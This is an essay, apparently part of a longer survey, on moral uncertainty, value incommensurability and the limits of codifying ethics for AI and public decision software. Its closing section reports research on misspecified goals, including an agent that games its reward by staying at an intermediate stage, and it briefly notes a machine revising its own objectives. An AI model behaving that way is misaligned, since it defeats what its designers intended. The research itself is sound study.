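Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory or principle is right, not doubt about the facts. One response is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be right, an approach philosophers call "my favourite theory". Another is to hedge by considering how much is at stake according to each theory.

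The usual way to hedge is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a theory, and credence is the degree of confidence that the theory is right, from 0 to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of option a is the sum, over all the theories, of credence times choiceworthiness:

W(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

Suppose a public research agency must approve or refuse a series of painful animal experiments that would bring a modest medical benefit. Its director is 70 percent confident in a theory in which only human interests count, and 30 percent confident in one in which animal suffering counts equally.

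| | Credence | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human interests count | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Animal suffering counts equally | 0.3 | −100 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −23 | 0 |

The director's favourite theory supports approval, but the less likely theory determines the result because its numbers are much larger. This can seem sensible, like insuring a house against an unlikely fire. But the same reasoning would let a theory with a credence of 1 percent determine the result if it rated approval at −10,000. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. An absolute prohibition is especially hard to represent, since any finite number seems too small and an infinite one would outweigh everything else.

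Someone must also choose whose credence to use in a program that advises a public body. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, replace credence with the share of the population that holds a theory. Their statistical model sorts people into a few classes according to their choices, and estimates the size of each class and how much its members value each option. The program can then calculate with these classes instead of a separate model of every person, which saves time when it has to decide quickly.

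This turns hedging into a way of combining people's views, and the result may not be fair. In Feffer and colleagues' model of averaging, a 30 percent minority won less than its share of disputes, but the model gave each group's weights the same overall size. Without that restriction, a minority whose theory assigns very large numbers can win every dispute.

### Why the scales may not match

The calculation assumes that 10 points in one theory are worth as much as 10 points in another. But utilitarians might measure welfare, while a theory of rights might measure how serious a violation is, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the two. If the numbers for the animal theory were a tenth as large, approval would score −10 instead of −100. Refusal would still rank above approval under that theory, and the ratios between its ratings would stay the same. Yet the expected choiceworthiness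 of approval would rise from −23 to 4, and the agency would choose approval.

A designer could require every theory's ratings to span the same range, such as 0 to 100. This prevents a theory from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it assumes that the stakes are equally high under every theory, which is one of the points on which the theories differ. Separately, ratings can be hard to compare even within a single theory.

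Borda scoring uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options, so the theories' scales don't affect the result. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed it for moral uncertainty, treating the theories as voters. An option gets one point from a theory for every option ranked below it, and the program multiplies the points by the credence in that theory. In the agency's case, approval gets 0.7 points and refusal 0.3. The animal theory can no longer win just because its numbers are larger. But the method would give the same answer if the animals suffered ten times as much, because it ignores how strongly a theory favours an option.

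The list of options can also change the result, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem. Suppose the agency could also refuse after one month or after two, and the delay would be a pure waste under both theories. The human theory ranks approval first and immediate refusal second, followed by the delayed refusals. The animal theory ranks immediate refusal first and approval last. Approval now gets 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. Immediate refusal gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 points and wins, so whoever drafted the list has reversed the decision by adding two pointless options.

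### A test on imaginary crashes

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda scoring on data from Moral Machine, the website about self-driving car crashes. They used the answers of 51,122 people who completed all 13 dilemmas, and wrote six principles as simple rules. Three were utilitarian and told the car to save the most living beings, the most human lives or the most years of human life. The other three were based on duties or rights, such as a rule to spare pedestrians crossing legally.

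The researchers measured how often each person's choices fitted each principle and treated the results as credences. They then created an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, divided among the principles in proportion to their average credence. The parliament judged the dilemmas by majority vote, by Borda scoring or by always following the principle with the most delegates. For each method, the researchers calculated how many of the six principles its decisions respected or violated on average.

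Borda scoring seemed to do well by this measure. But results varied widely between dilemmas, and Kuilman and colleagues argue that it would be misleading to claim that any method was significantly better. Every dilemma had only two options, so the test could not show how Borda scoring performs with longer lists. Here it differed from majority voting mainly in that delegates could give both options a zero when their principle favoured neither.

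The measure is also questionable. It counts a violation of each principle equally, whatever is at stake, and an option that saves the most people may satisfy several utilitarian principles at once. Some of the rules are crude. To estimate years of life, the researchers assumed that every child was 10, every adult 35 and every older person 60, and that everyone would live to 85. They left out virtue ethics because it is hard to turn into a rule. They warn that no voting method can make up for badly formulated or missing principles.

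### Language models in place of rules

Researchers can avoid writing such rules by asking a language model to apply each theory. In *AMULED* (2026), Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan do this for five families of theories, based on consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. For each family, language models assign a degree of belief to each possible action. The system combines these beliefs using a method that engineers developed for conflicting sensor readings, then uses the result as a reward to retrain a simulated agent.

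In one simulation, an agent had to fetch milk while passing babies, some crying and some asleep. Retraining made the agent attend to 63 percent more crying babies and disturb 60 percent fewer sleeping ones, while its route became only 5 percent longer. In another simulation, about driving and rescuing people, the agent rescued 38 percent more people than agents trained on human feedback did.

Hardly anyone would dispute the outcomes of either simulation, so they are a weak test of what the system would do when the theories seriously disagree. The comparison with sensors is also doubtful. If two thermometers differ, at least one is wrong because both measure the same temperature, but a theory of duty and a theory of welfare may not be measuring the same thing. Dubey and colleagues also express every theory's ratings as degrees of belief, which puts the theories on a common scale but does not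 show that their stakes are comparable.

### When every theory agrees and the total disagrees

If every theory rates one option above another, a program that hedges across the theories must give the better-rated option the higher expected choiceworthiness, provided it uses the same credences for both options. This is the weak Pareto principle, applied to theories instead of voters.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that the principle can fail if credences depend on the context. They argue that a theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less weight when the program cannot predict them reliably. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

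The robot applies two theories. Under act utilitarianism, it should calculate which action does the most good. Under two-level utilitarianism, it should follow useful rules where they exist and calculate only where they don't. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin. Both theories favour the left room.

The initial credences are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for the two-level theory. The robot is bad at predicting consequences, so it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory's rating depends on a calculation. That applies to both theories in the left room, but only to act utilitarianism in the right room. For each room, the robot then rescales the two credences so they add up to 1.

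| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: rating | 1 | 0 |
| Act utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: rating | 4 | 3 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although each theory rates the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. The class includes expected choiceworthiness, whether credences change by multiplication, as here, or by a more cautious rule that uses the lowest relevant number.

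They regard the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern found within groups can reverse when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the theory that gives the left room its lower rating gets most of the weight for that room, while the theory that gives the right room its higher rating gets most of the weight for that one.

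The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were a better guide to how departments treated women than the overall figures, which were misleading. By analogy, the robot should trust the ratings of the separate theories, which both favour the left room. The robot raises the right room's total by giving less weight to the rating of 0 that act utilitarianism gives that room.

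There might still be a good reason to save the patient. The patient will certainly die without help, whereas the insulin matters only if the blockade continues, and the robot may be wrong about that. But this is doubt about the facts, and each theory could account for it by rating the insulin lower. The theories might then disagree, or both favour the patient, without any change in the robot's credence in them. If the robot lowers its credence in a theory because its own forecasts are poor, it is treating doubt about the facts as evidence against the theory.

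Context-dependent credences are less risky in decision support than in a robot that acts alone. A program can display each theory's ranking next to the combined score. If every theory favours one option but the combined score favours another, an official can see this and ask why before deciding.

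## Whether all values can be put on one scale

Software that adds up weighted features, or the ratings of several moral theories, needs a common scale. Critics such as Génova and colleagues doubt that one exists. They usually mix three claims.

- No common unit: nothing measures both liberty and equality in the way that money measures the price of both bread and shoes.
- No ranking: there are pairs of options of which neither is better, although they are not equally good.
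- No trading: people must never give up certain values in exchange for others, however much they would gain.

People can rank values without a common unit for measuring them. City officials may have no unit for comparing health with natural beauty and still know that a large hospital matters more than a strip of weeds. Someone who thinks no amount of convenience could justify torture has also made a ranking, placing the avoidance of torture above convenience.

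The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values have no common unit. He thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are separate values, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without losing something important. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) interprets Berlin to mean that more information would not help resolve these conflicts, because there are no correct weights to discover.

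Joseph Raz argued that some options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells his example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. Raz called such options incomparable. Other philosophers call them incommensurable, or use "incomparable" more narrowly. Raz also thought that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. People are indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and in Raz's view a person who would put a price on companionship is incapable of it.

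Elizabeth Anderson comes closest to ruling out trade-offs between values. She argues that goods can play such different roles in our thinking that comparing their overall value makes no sense. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes to each of them, not which is worth more, so a program that gave the mother 90 points and the friend 70 would be no help. The philosopher Ruth Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods. Even if Anderson is right, it could still be acceptable for the woman to give up the friendship, but not on the grounds that it has the lower score.

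### The small-improvement argument

Raz's reasoning about careers also applies to public decisions. Suppose a city owns an old forest and could clear it to build a hospital with 200 beds. After studying both options, the councillors think neither is better.

1. The hospital is neither better nor worse than the forest.
2. A hospital with 201 beds is better than one with 200.
3. The hospital with 201 beds is not better than the forest.
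4. If the 200-bed hospital and the forest were equally good, anything better than that hospital would also be better than the forest.
5. Therefore they are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

If two parcels weigh exactly the same, adding a gram to one tips the scales. Likewise, if two options are equally good, adding a bed to one should settle the choice, but here it doesn't. The argument depends on premises 1 and 3, which are judgements about the case. A utilitarian who measures the value of both trees and beds by their effect on welfare would reject at least one of these premises.

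Survey designers could use the same test. A respondent in the kidney study who asked for a coin flip may have thought the two patients equal or been unable to rank them. Researchers could add a month to one patient's expected survival and ask again. If the respondent still wants a coin flip, she probably didn't consider the patients equal, unless she ignores differences as small as a month.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people who must choose between options they cannot rank may choose differently on another day, which makes them look irrational in a program's model of their choices. This may explain some of the wavering that Boerstler and colleagues observed on hard pairs of patients.

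### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one of the city's options really is better and the councillors don't know which. That would also explain why the extra bed doesn't settle the choice, since adding it makes the hospital only slightly more likely to be the better option. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. The choice would have stayed hard even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

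This reply works against the claim that the councillors don't know the consequences. But they might not know the values, such as how many patients' lives a forest is worth, and it is hard to see how they could rule that out. Wang describes the view that they don't know the values as a minority one among philosophers. If this view is right, the correct weights exist and the problem is to find them.

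Broome (1997) gives another explanation in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* He imagines a government deciding whether to preserve a rainforest or exploit it. Exploiting it is better if the economic benefits are enormous, and preserving it is better if they are minute. For some benefits in between, there may be no determinate answer. In the city's case, the possible hospitals could range from 10 beds to 5,000, and there might be no determinate answer for those with 150 to 400.

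According to Raz, within this zone, it is false that the hospital is better and false that the forest is better. Broome thinks these statements are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

1. The edges of the zone seem blurred. It is hard to believe that 400 beds leave the matter open and 401 make the hospital better.
2. If Raz were right about the zone, then at its blurred upper edge it would be false that the forest is better, but not quite false that the hospital is.
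3. That would give the hospital an advantage, and the slightest advantage is enough to make one thing better than another. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
4. So the hospital would be better at every point on the edge, and the edge would not be blurred after all.
5. A zone of Raz's kind must therefore have sharp edges. If the edges are blurred, the whole zone is vague.

To defend step 3, Broome imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. The two candidates are Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but whether Exe is greater than Wye has no clear answer. Broome thinks the suburb should plainly go to Exe. But someone could agree and still doubt that Exe is greater, since Exe may just be the safer choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle. The view can survive without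 it, though. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases anyway.

### Chang's fourth relation

Chang thinks people overlook a fourth way in which two things can compare, which she calls being "on a par". In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She thinks that neither was, and that they were too different to be equally creative, but that they are still comparable. Her argument for their comparability, the chaining argument, can be adapted to the city.

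1. A clinic with one bed is clearly worse than the forest, so the two are comparable.
2. If a clinic or hospital is comparable with the forest, adding one bed cannot make it incomparable.
3. By adding one bed at a time, one reaches the hospital with 200 beds.
4. Therefore that hospital is comparable with the forest.

According to the small-improvement argument, neither option is better and they aren't equal, so they must stand in some fourth relation. Step 2 is the weak point because it resembles a well-known fallacy. Losing a single hair never seems to make a man bald, but he ends up bald if he keeps losing them one at a time. Chang accepts that she must show that her argument doesn't rely on vagueness in this way. She points out that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, such as by deciding how little hair counts as bald. She thinks such a ruling leaves the real question open in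 a hard choice.

The dispute affects what the city may do. If "better" is merely vague, the council can draw a line at 250 beds, much as the law sets an age of adulthood. If the plans are on a par, Chang thinks parity alone never permits a coin flip, although another reason, such as lack of time, might. Wang would flip a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not in the case of Sartre's student.

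### Strict priority and rights

The philosopher James Griffin distinguished two ways one value can outrank another. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. He called a weaker relation discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other, but smaller amounts may not. Both relations rank values, but trumping can be impossible to express as a single score.

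The economist Gérard Debreu published the standard example in 1954. Suppose a government ranks policies by how well they protect a right, and uses prosperity only to break ties. Protection and prosperity can each take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a single score reproduces this ranking.

1. At any given level of protection, a policy with prosperity 1 must score higher than one with prosperity 0. There is a gap between the two scores.
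2. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers.
3. The gap for a higher level of protection lies entirely above the gap for a lower one, so every level gets a different fraction.
4. But there are more levels than fractions. Mathematicians can put all fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1.
5. So no such score exists.

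Software can give one value absolute priority over another by storing two numbers for each option and comparing the second only when the first are equal. Benavoli and colleagues propose this kind of ranking for AI systems, so that no gain on a task could outweigh an instruction to shut down. A single score can also work if the protected value has a limited number of levels. For example, the original lung score put children ahead of adults regardless of the difference in distance.

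Risk is a worse problem for strict priority, because almost any policy puts someone's rights at slight risk. A government that followed the rule would have to spend all its money on reducing such risks before it built a school. It could ignore risks below one in a million, but it would then be trading rights off against other things.

Rights may also constrain what officials do, rather than serve as goals for them to promote. Suppose the police could prevent criminals from wrongfully imprisoning five people by wrongfully imprisoning one person themselves. A program that minimises wrongful imprisonments would recommend doing so, but a constraint against wrongful imprisonment would forbid it. Software can handle constraints by removing forbidden options before it scores the rest, provided someone has specified which options violate a right.

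### Rewriting theories as rankings

Some philosophers think that any moral theory, including one with constraints, can be restated as a ranking of outcomes, with whatever the theory requires at the top. For example, the police could rank their own wrongful imprisonment of one person as worse than criminals' wrongful imprisonment of five. If this always worked, a program that ranks outcomes could follow any theory.

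Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that values can't always be put on one scale. He took consequentialism to mean that there is one ranking of outcomes and that people ought to bring about the best available outcome. A moral theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

- The ranking is the same for everyone. The constraint on the police fails this condition, because criminals who followed it would have to put their own violations at the bottom instead.
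- At least one option is always permissible. Some theories allow for tragic dilemmas in which whatever a person does is wrong, whereas a ranking of a few options always has a top.
- The verdicts on different sets of options fit together.

A rescue case can show how a theory might fail the last condition. A volunteer would lose an arm if she entered a burning building. If one child is inside, she may save the child or stay out. If two children are inside and she could save both while losing only the arm, she may save both or stay out, but she may not save only one. Saving one child therefore ranks level with staying out in the first case and below it in the second. A defender could say that saving one child while abandoning another is a different outcome from saving an only child. But if a theory can distinguish outcomes in whatever way it needs, any set of verdicts will fit some ranking.

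A public body does not need the first condition, because its software needs only the body's own ranking. A more serious problem is that someone has to know what a theory requires before rewriting it as a ranking. The ranking records what the theory requires in familiar cases, so a designer cannot use it to work out what the theory implies about a new one.

### Whether the numbers should count

John Taurek argued in 1977 that even lives cannot be added together. In his example, one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He reasoned that each of the six could lose only their own life, so nobody would suffer the loss of five. He also thought that if the drug belonged to the one, that person could permissibly keep it, which would be odd if everyone had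 to regard five deaths as the worse outcome.

A common reply to Taurek starts with one person on each side, where flipping a coin seems fair, and then adds a second person to one side. If the coin still decides, the newcomer's life seems to have made no difference. Taurek can answer that it does make a difference, because the newcomer now has an even chance of being saved too. The reply resembles the small-improvement argument, with an extra person in place of the extra bed.

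If Taurek is right, a kidney exchange program that always maximizes the number of transplants rests on a mistake. But he made an exception that covers many public bodies. When a rescue service belongs to everyone, the people it serves may have agreed in advance that it should save the larger group, because that policy improves each person's chances. So even someone who denies that five deaths are worse than one can accept software that favors saving the larger group, as long as the people it serves have reason to accept the policy beforehand.

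### Software that leaves options unranked

Software can rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked, which is called a partial order. The simplest kind ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Options that no other option beats in this way are called Pareto optimal.

Wang describes a 2020 liver transplant study that used this method. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of distribution policies, recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access, and discarded the policies that others beat. They left policymakers to choose among the rest.

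Keeping only the Pareto-optimal options removes bad ones, but it doesn't show which choices among the rest are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, because the cake does better on one objective. Two options that a person finds exactly equal can also both be Pareto optimal.

One proposal is to give the software several sets of weights for the values, each of which a reasonable person could hold. If the same option comes out best under every set, the software ranks it first. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either.

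Suppose the city rates the forest 10 for health and 80 for nature, and the 200-bed hospital 80 for health and 10 for nature. The council accepts any weight for health between 40 and 60 percent, and nature gets the rest.

| Plan | Health 40% | Health 60% | Compared with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 52 | 38 | |
| 200-bed hospital | 38 | 52 | hard choice |
| 201-bed hospital | 38.2 | 52.2 | hard choice |
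| 50-bed clinic | 14 | 16 | worse |
| 200-bed hospital that spares half the forest | 59 | 66 | better |

The Pareto method would not rank even the clinic and the forest, because the clinic does more for health. The program can rank them if it uses the sets of weights. It also passes the small-improvement test, because the extra bed makes the hospital better under every set of weights, but not enough to beat the forest under all of them.

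If a designer saves effort by storing only each plan's range of scores and leaving plans unranked when their ranges overlap, the program cannot rank 201 beds above 200. Chang proves more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that such ranges cannot represent options on a par.

Someone still has to choose the limits on the weights. This council accepts a weight of 40 percent but not 39, the kind of sharp cutoff that Broome found implausible. Wide limits leave many pairs of options unranked, while narrow ones come close to using a single set of weights. Wang hasn't tested the design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than ordinary scoring.

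A program that leaves options unranked can also lead its users to a worse option than the one they started with. Suppose the council has approved the 200-bed hospital. It may switch to keeping the forest, since neither is better, and a year later switch again to a hospital with 190 beds. Each switch is permissible on its own, but the city has lost ten beds and gained nothing in return. Broome answers that people who change their minds should disown their earlier choice. Software could help by recording what the council has given up and warning it before it accepts something worse.

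### Returning hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can then resolve them by commitment. She thinks committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason for choosing it, which study could not have revealed beforehand. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she accepts that redesigning AI in this way will be expensive.

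*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are building simplified versions. In one application, a program helps a hiring committee assess candidates. When two candidates are on a par, the program prompts the committee to say which values matter most for the job, and the answer affects later rankings as well as the current one. The committee therefore doesn't face the same hard choice every time, but its commitments gradually become something like weights.

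Commitment is easier to understand for one person than for a city. A woman who commits to a career in law takes on the life that comes with it. When a council commits to a hospital, it also binds residents who would have committed to the forest, and it is not obvious why the council's commitment should give those residents a reason to favor the hospital.

Returning the choice to a person is also sometimes impractical. Driving may involve many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and a car that handed them all to the passenger would be dangerous. Wang considers two alternatives. The machine could pick at random, which is fast and possibly fair but makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Or it could revise its own objectives until it had a preference. People do this when they deliberate, but Wang doubts that current systems can do it the same way, and he warns that a machine free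 to change its objectives might adopt dangerous ones.

### Fixed weights and the need to choose

Spizzirri thinks designs like these only postpone the problem, because when a system acts, it has to select one of the options it left unranked. It can apply a hidden weighting, which suppresses the conflict between values, or choose arbitrarily, which means not following values at all. It can also ask a person, but there are too many decisions for people to make each one. He concludes that fixing values in advance is not enough to keep an increasingly capable and independent AI system in line with what people care about.

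A natural reply is that a public body must choose anyway. The lungs will go to somebody, and the city will either clear the forest or keep it. If the city keeps the forest when the alternative is 200 beds, and later clears a similar one for 400, it has treated a forest as worth between 200 and 400 beds. On this view, software only makes an existing trade-off explicit.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid the choice, and Spizzirri's dilemma is as awkward for a committee as for a program. But a choice is weaker evidence of someone's values than the reply requires. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in each case. Even a consistent pattern of choices, like the one behind the old lung rankings, may not reflect anyone's values.

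The need to choose also does not show that only one trade-off is acceptable. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen held that a choice can be justified if no other option is better, which would allow the council to choose either plan. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) also argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. A council that accepts this can adopt the hospital's weights without claiming that they are the correct ones.

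Spizzirri objects only to specifications that people have closed to revision, and he accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. The lung score is such a tool, and OPTN has changed the weights in response to results. Spizzirri would call each new version another snapshot that will go out of date, but regular replacement may be good enough for a ranking that affects one kind of decision.

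A score is easier to revise well if people know the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) criticizes preference rankings for recording what someone chose but not why. If the council kept the forest because it prevents floods, a new flood barrier should reopen the question, but the barrier is irrelevant if the council kept the forest because of its age. A later council cannot learn which reason applied from the weights alone.

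A public body also has a moral reason to settle on one set of weights, even if several are permissible. If a transplant programme chose its weights afresh in every close case, one patient might get lungs because the committee favoured urgency on Monday, and a similar patient might miss out because it favoured long-term survival on Tuesday. Each decision could be defensible on its own, but the second patient would have a fair complaint.

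## Whether the list of relevant features can be complete

Even a well-chosen set of weights covers only the features on the list. According to the completeness objection, software will always miss some morally relevant feature, and nobody should rely on a verdict that leaves one out. Critics need the first claim because designers could otherwise complete the list, and the second because omissions that never changed a verdict would be harmless.

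### Why a list might never be finished

The best-known argument that the list can never be complete comes from McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. He rejects codifiability, the claim that a finite set of rules can state what is right and be applied by someone without moral judgement. If a thoughtful woman wrote down everything she thinks morality requires, McDowell expects that she would sooner or later meet a case where following her rules mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because her outlook never fitted a formula.

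Particularists think that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that one might call him the forefather of particularism.

McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person notices other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that somebody has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone else. To be reliably kind, a person must also be able to tell when fairness matters more. McDowell thinks the same is true of every virtue, so a programmer could not build a kindness module and a fairness module separately and then add up their outputs.

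He also doubts that good people weigh reasons at all. When courage requires someone to stay at her post, the danger is no reason to leave, rather than a reason that duty outweighs. A plain weighted sum cannot represent this, since danger always subtracts something from the score. A programmer could set the weight to zero in certain situations, but would then have to specify those situations.

McDowell offers little direct evidence for uncodifiability, which he thinks should be obvious to anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* argues from experience that there may be no moral principles without exceptions. Philosophers have searched for them without success, just as they have spent whole careers failing to define knowledge or truth exactly. But philosophers usually look for principles short enough to state in a sentence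 or two, so their failure is weaker evidence against a principle with ten thousand clauses, which a computer could store easily.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy supports particularism with holism about reasons, the claim that whether a feature counts for an act, against it or not at all depends on what else is true. The pleasure an event would give people is normally a reason to hold it, but the crowd's pleasure at a public execution is a reason against holding it.

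Holism is a problem for software that gives pleasure a fixed positive weight, but a written rule can accommodate it. The rule "Pleasure counts in favour unless people take it in someone's suffering" lets pleasure count against an act in some cases. Some philosophers accept holism and believe in principles, while others reject both. To conclude that the list can never be complete, a particularist must also claim that there will always be more exceptions. The rule about pleasure already needs another exception for audiences who enjoy a tragedy on stage, and Dancy sees no reason to expect the exceptions to end.

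### Ross's list and the pattern argument

W. D. Ross proposed a short list in 1930. He thought people have duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs they have done, repay kindness, distribute benefits justly, do good, improve themselves and avoid harming others. Each duty always counts for something, although another may outweigh it. A follower of Ross could answer the execution example by saying that only innocent pleasure was ever good.

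A designer could start from these seven duties, but they would help her only a little. Ross did not claim that the list was complete, and he gave no formula for settling conflicts between duties, which he left to judgement in the particular case. The duties are also abstract. To make a kidney program "do good", she would still have to decide whether caring for an elderly parent counts, so she would face the difficulty of listing the facts that fall under each duty.

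Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, make a more ambitious argument for principles, based on how people learn moral words.

1. People learn to use words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They then apply the words to new cases, and others usually understand them.
3. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common that one could describe without using moral words.
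4. So there is a pattern linking the plain facts of a case to the moral verdict, and people can learn it.

Their example is a broken promise. Someone hears about it and thinks it was wrong. Then she learns that the promise had to be broken to save a life, and decides it was right. Finally she learns that many more people died because the promise was broken, and returns to her original view. Other people can follow both changes in her verdict because each responds to a new fact.

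Step 3 is the disputed one. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defends the view that right acts may have no natural feature in common, and argues that the case against it is unconvincing. McDowell would object that a hidden formula makes learning harder to explain. If kindness were a formula, a child would have to guess it from only a few examples and a little explanation of why they were kind. McDowell thinks children learn what kindness is because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers, and so find the same things similar.

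Humour suggests how this could work. People learn the word "funny" from examples, though nobody can say what all funny things have in common apart from making people laugh. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that if people's reactions are regular enough to learn from, there is still a pattern in what causes them. This seems reasonable, but the pattern might exist and still be too complicated for anyone to write down as a list of features for a transplant program.

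### Learning from examples instead of rules

A program trained on examples might pick up such a pattern without anyone stating it. It learns more like McDowell's pupil than like someone studying a rulebook, so an objection to written rules may not apply to it.

Training a program only partly escapes the problem, because once training ends, the program is a fixed calculation that a patient clerk could carry out by hand without any moral judgement. If no finite set of instructions gets every case right, the trained program won't either. But the human brain also appears to be a finite physical system, so a critic who makes this argument has to explain why the brain is different. McDowell objects to the idea that people's judgements follow from principles they could state. He does not deny that some physiological mechanism lies behind their behaviour, and his objection leaves open whether a machine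 could match their judgements.

McDowell takes an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein that is more troubling for trained programs. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Every answer up to 1,000 fitted the rule, but no finite series of correct answers could have guaranteed that he would continue correctly.

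People rarely worry that a child will do this, and McDowell attributes their confidence to the way of life they share with the child. A program doesn't share that way of life and has only a record of verdicts from people who do. It could match human judgement on a thousand pairs of kidney patients and then treat the first pregnant patient in a way nobody would accept. Successful tests on new cases are good evidence of how it will handle similar cases, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual ones.

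Training doesn't help with features the program never receives. In the hybrid method for allocating kidneys, people choose the features in advance and the program learns only their weights. If nobody has listed pregnancy, the program can't learn a weight for it, however many examples it is trained on.

### What an omission costs

If the critics are right that the list will always leave something out, whether this spoils the verdict depends on how the software uses the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model with several assumptions to study the worst case, in which a machine pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can.

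- A person cares about several features of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
- Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another.
- The machine's goal mentions only some of the features, and it keeps improving those until it can do no better.

If the machine reaches a final state, every feature omitted from the list will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve a listed feature, so the state would not be final.

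For example, suppose a health department has 10 units of money to divide between treatment, x, and prevention, y. The true value of a plan is √x + √y, so the first unit spent on either does more good than the tenth. The department's software accounts only for treatment.

| Treatment | Prevention | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the department starts with 1 unit for treatment, the software raises the true value until the money is evenly split, then lowers it. Once all the money goes to treatment, the result is worse than at the start and 29 percent below the best plan. An official who checked the software early on would have seen only improvement.

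The loss is limited here because spending on prevention cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers unlimited losses and requires stronger assumptions. Changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of a feature does less good or is harder to produce. An omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough. Under these assumptions, there is no limit to how bad the result can be, whichever features the designer listed and however the machine carries out its task.

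A complete list would not remove the danger, because a small error in the values can also be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that is rewarded a little for reaching a useful intermediate stage and a lot for reaching the real objective. After reaching the objective, the agent must spend a long time in a state that earns it little, so it can earn more on average by staying at the intermediate stage forever and never achieving what its designer wanted.

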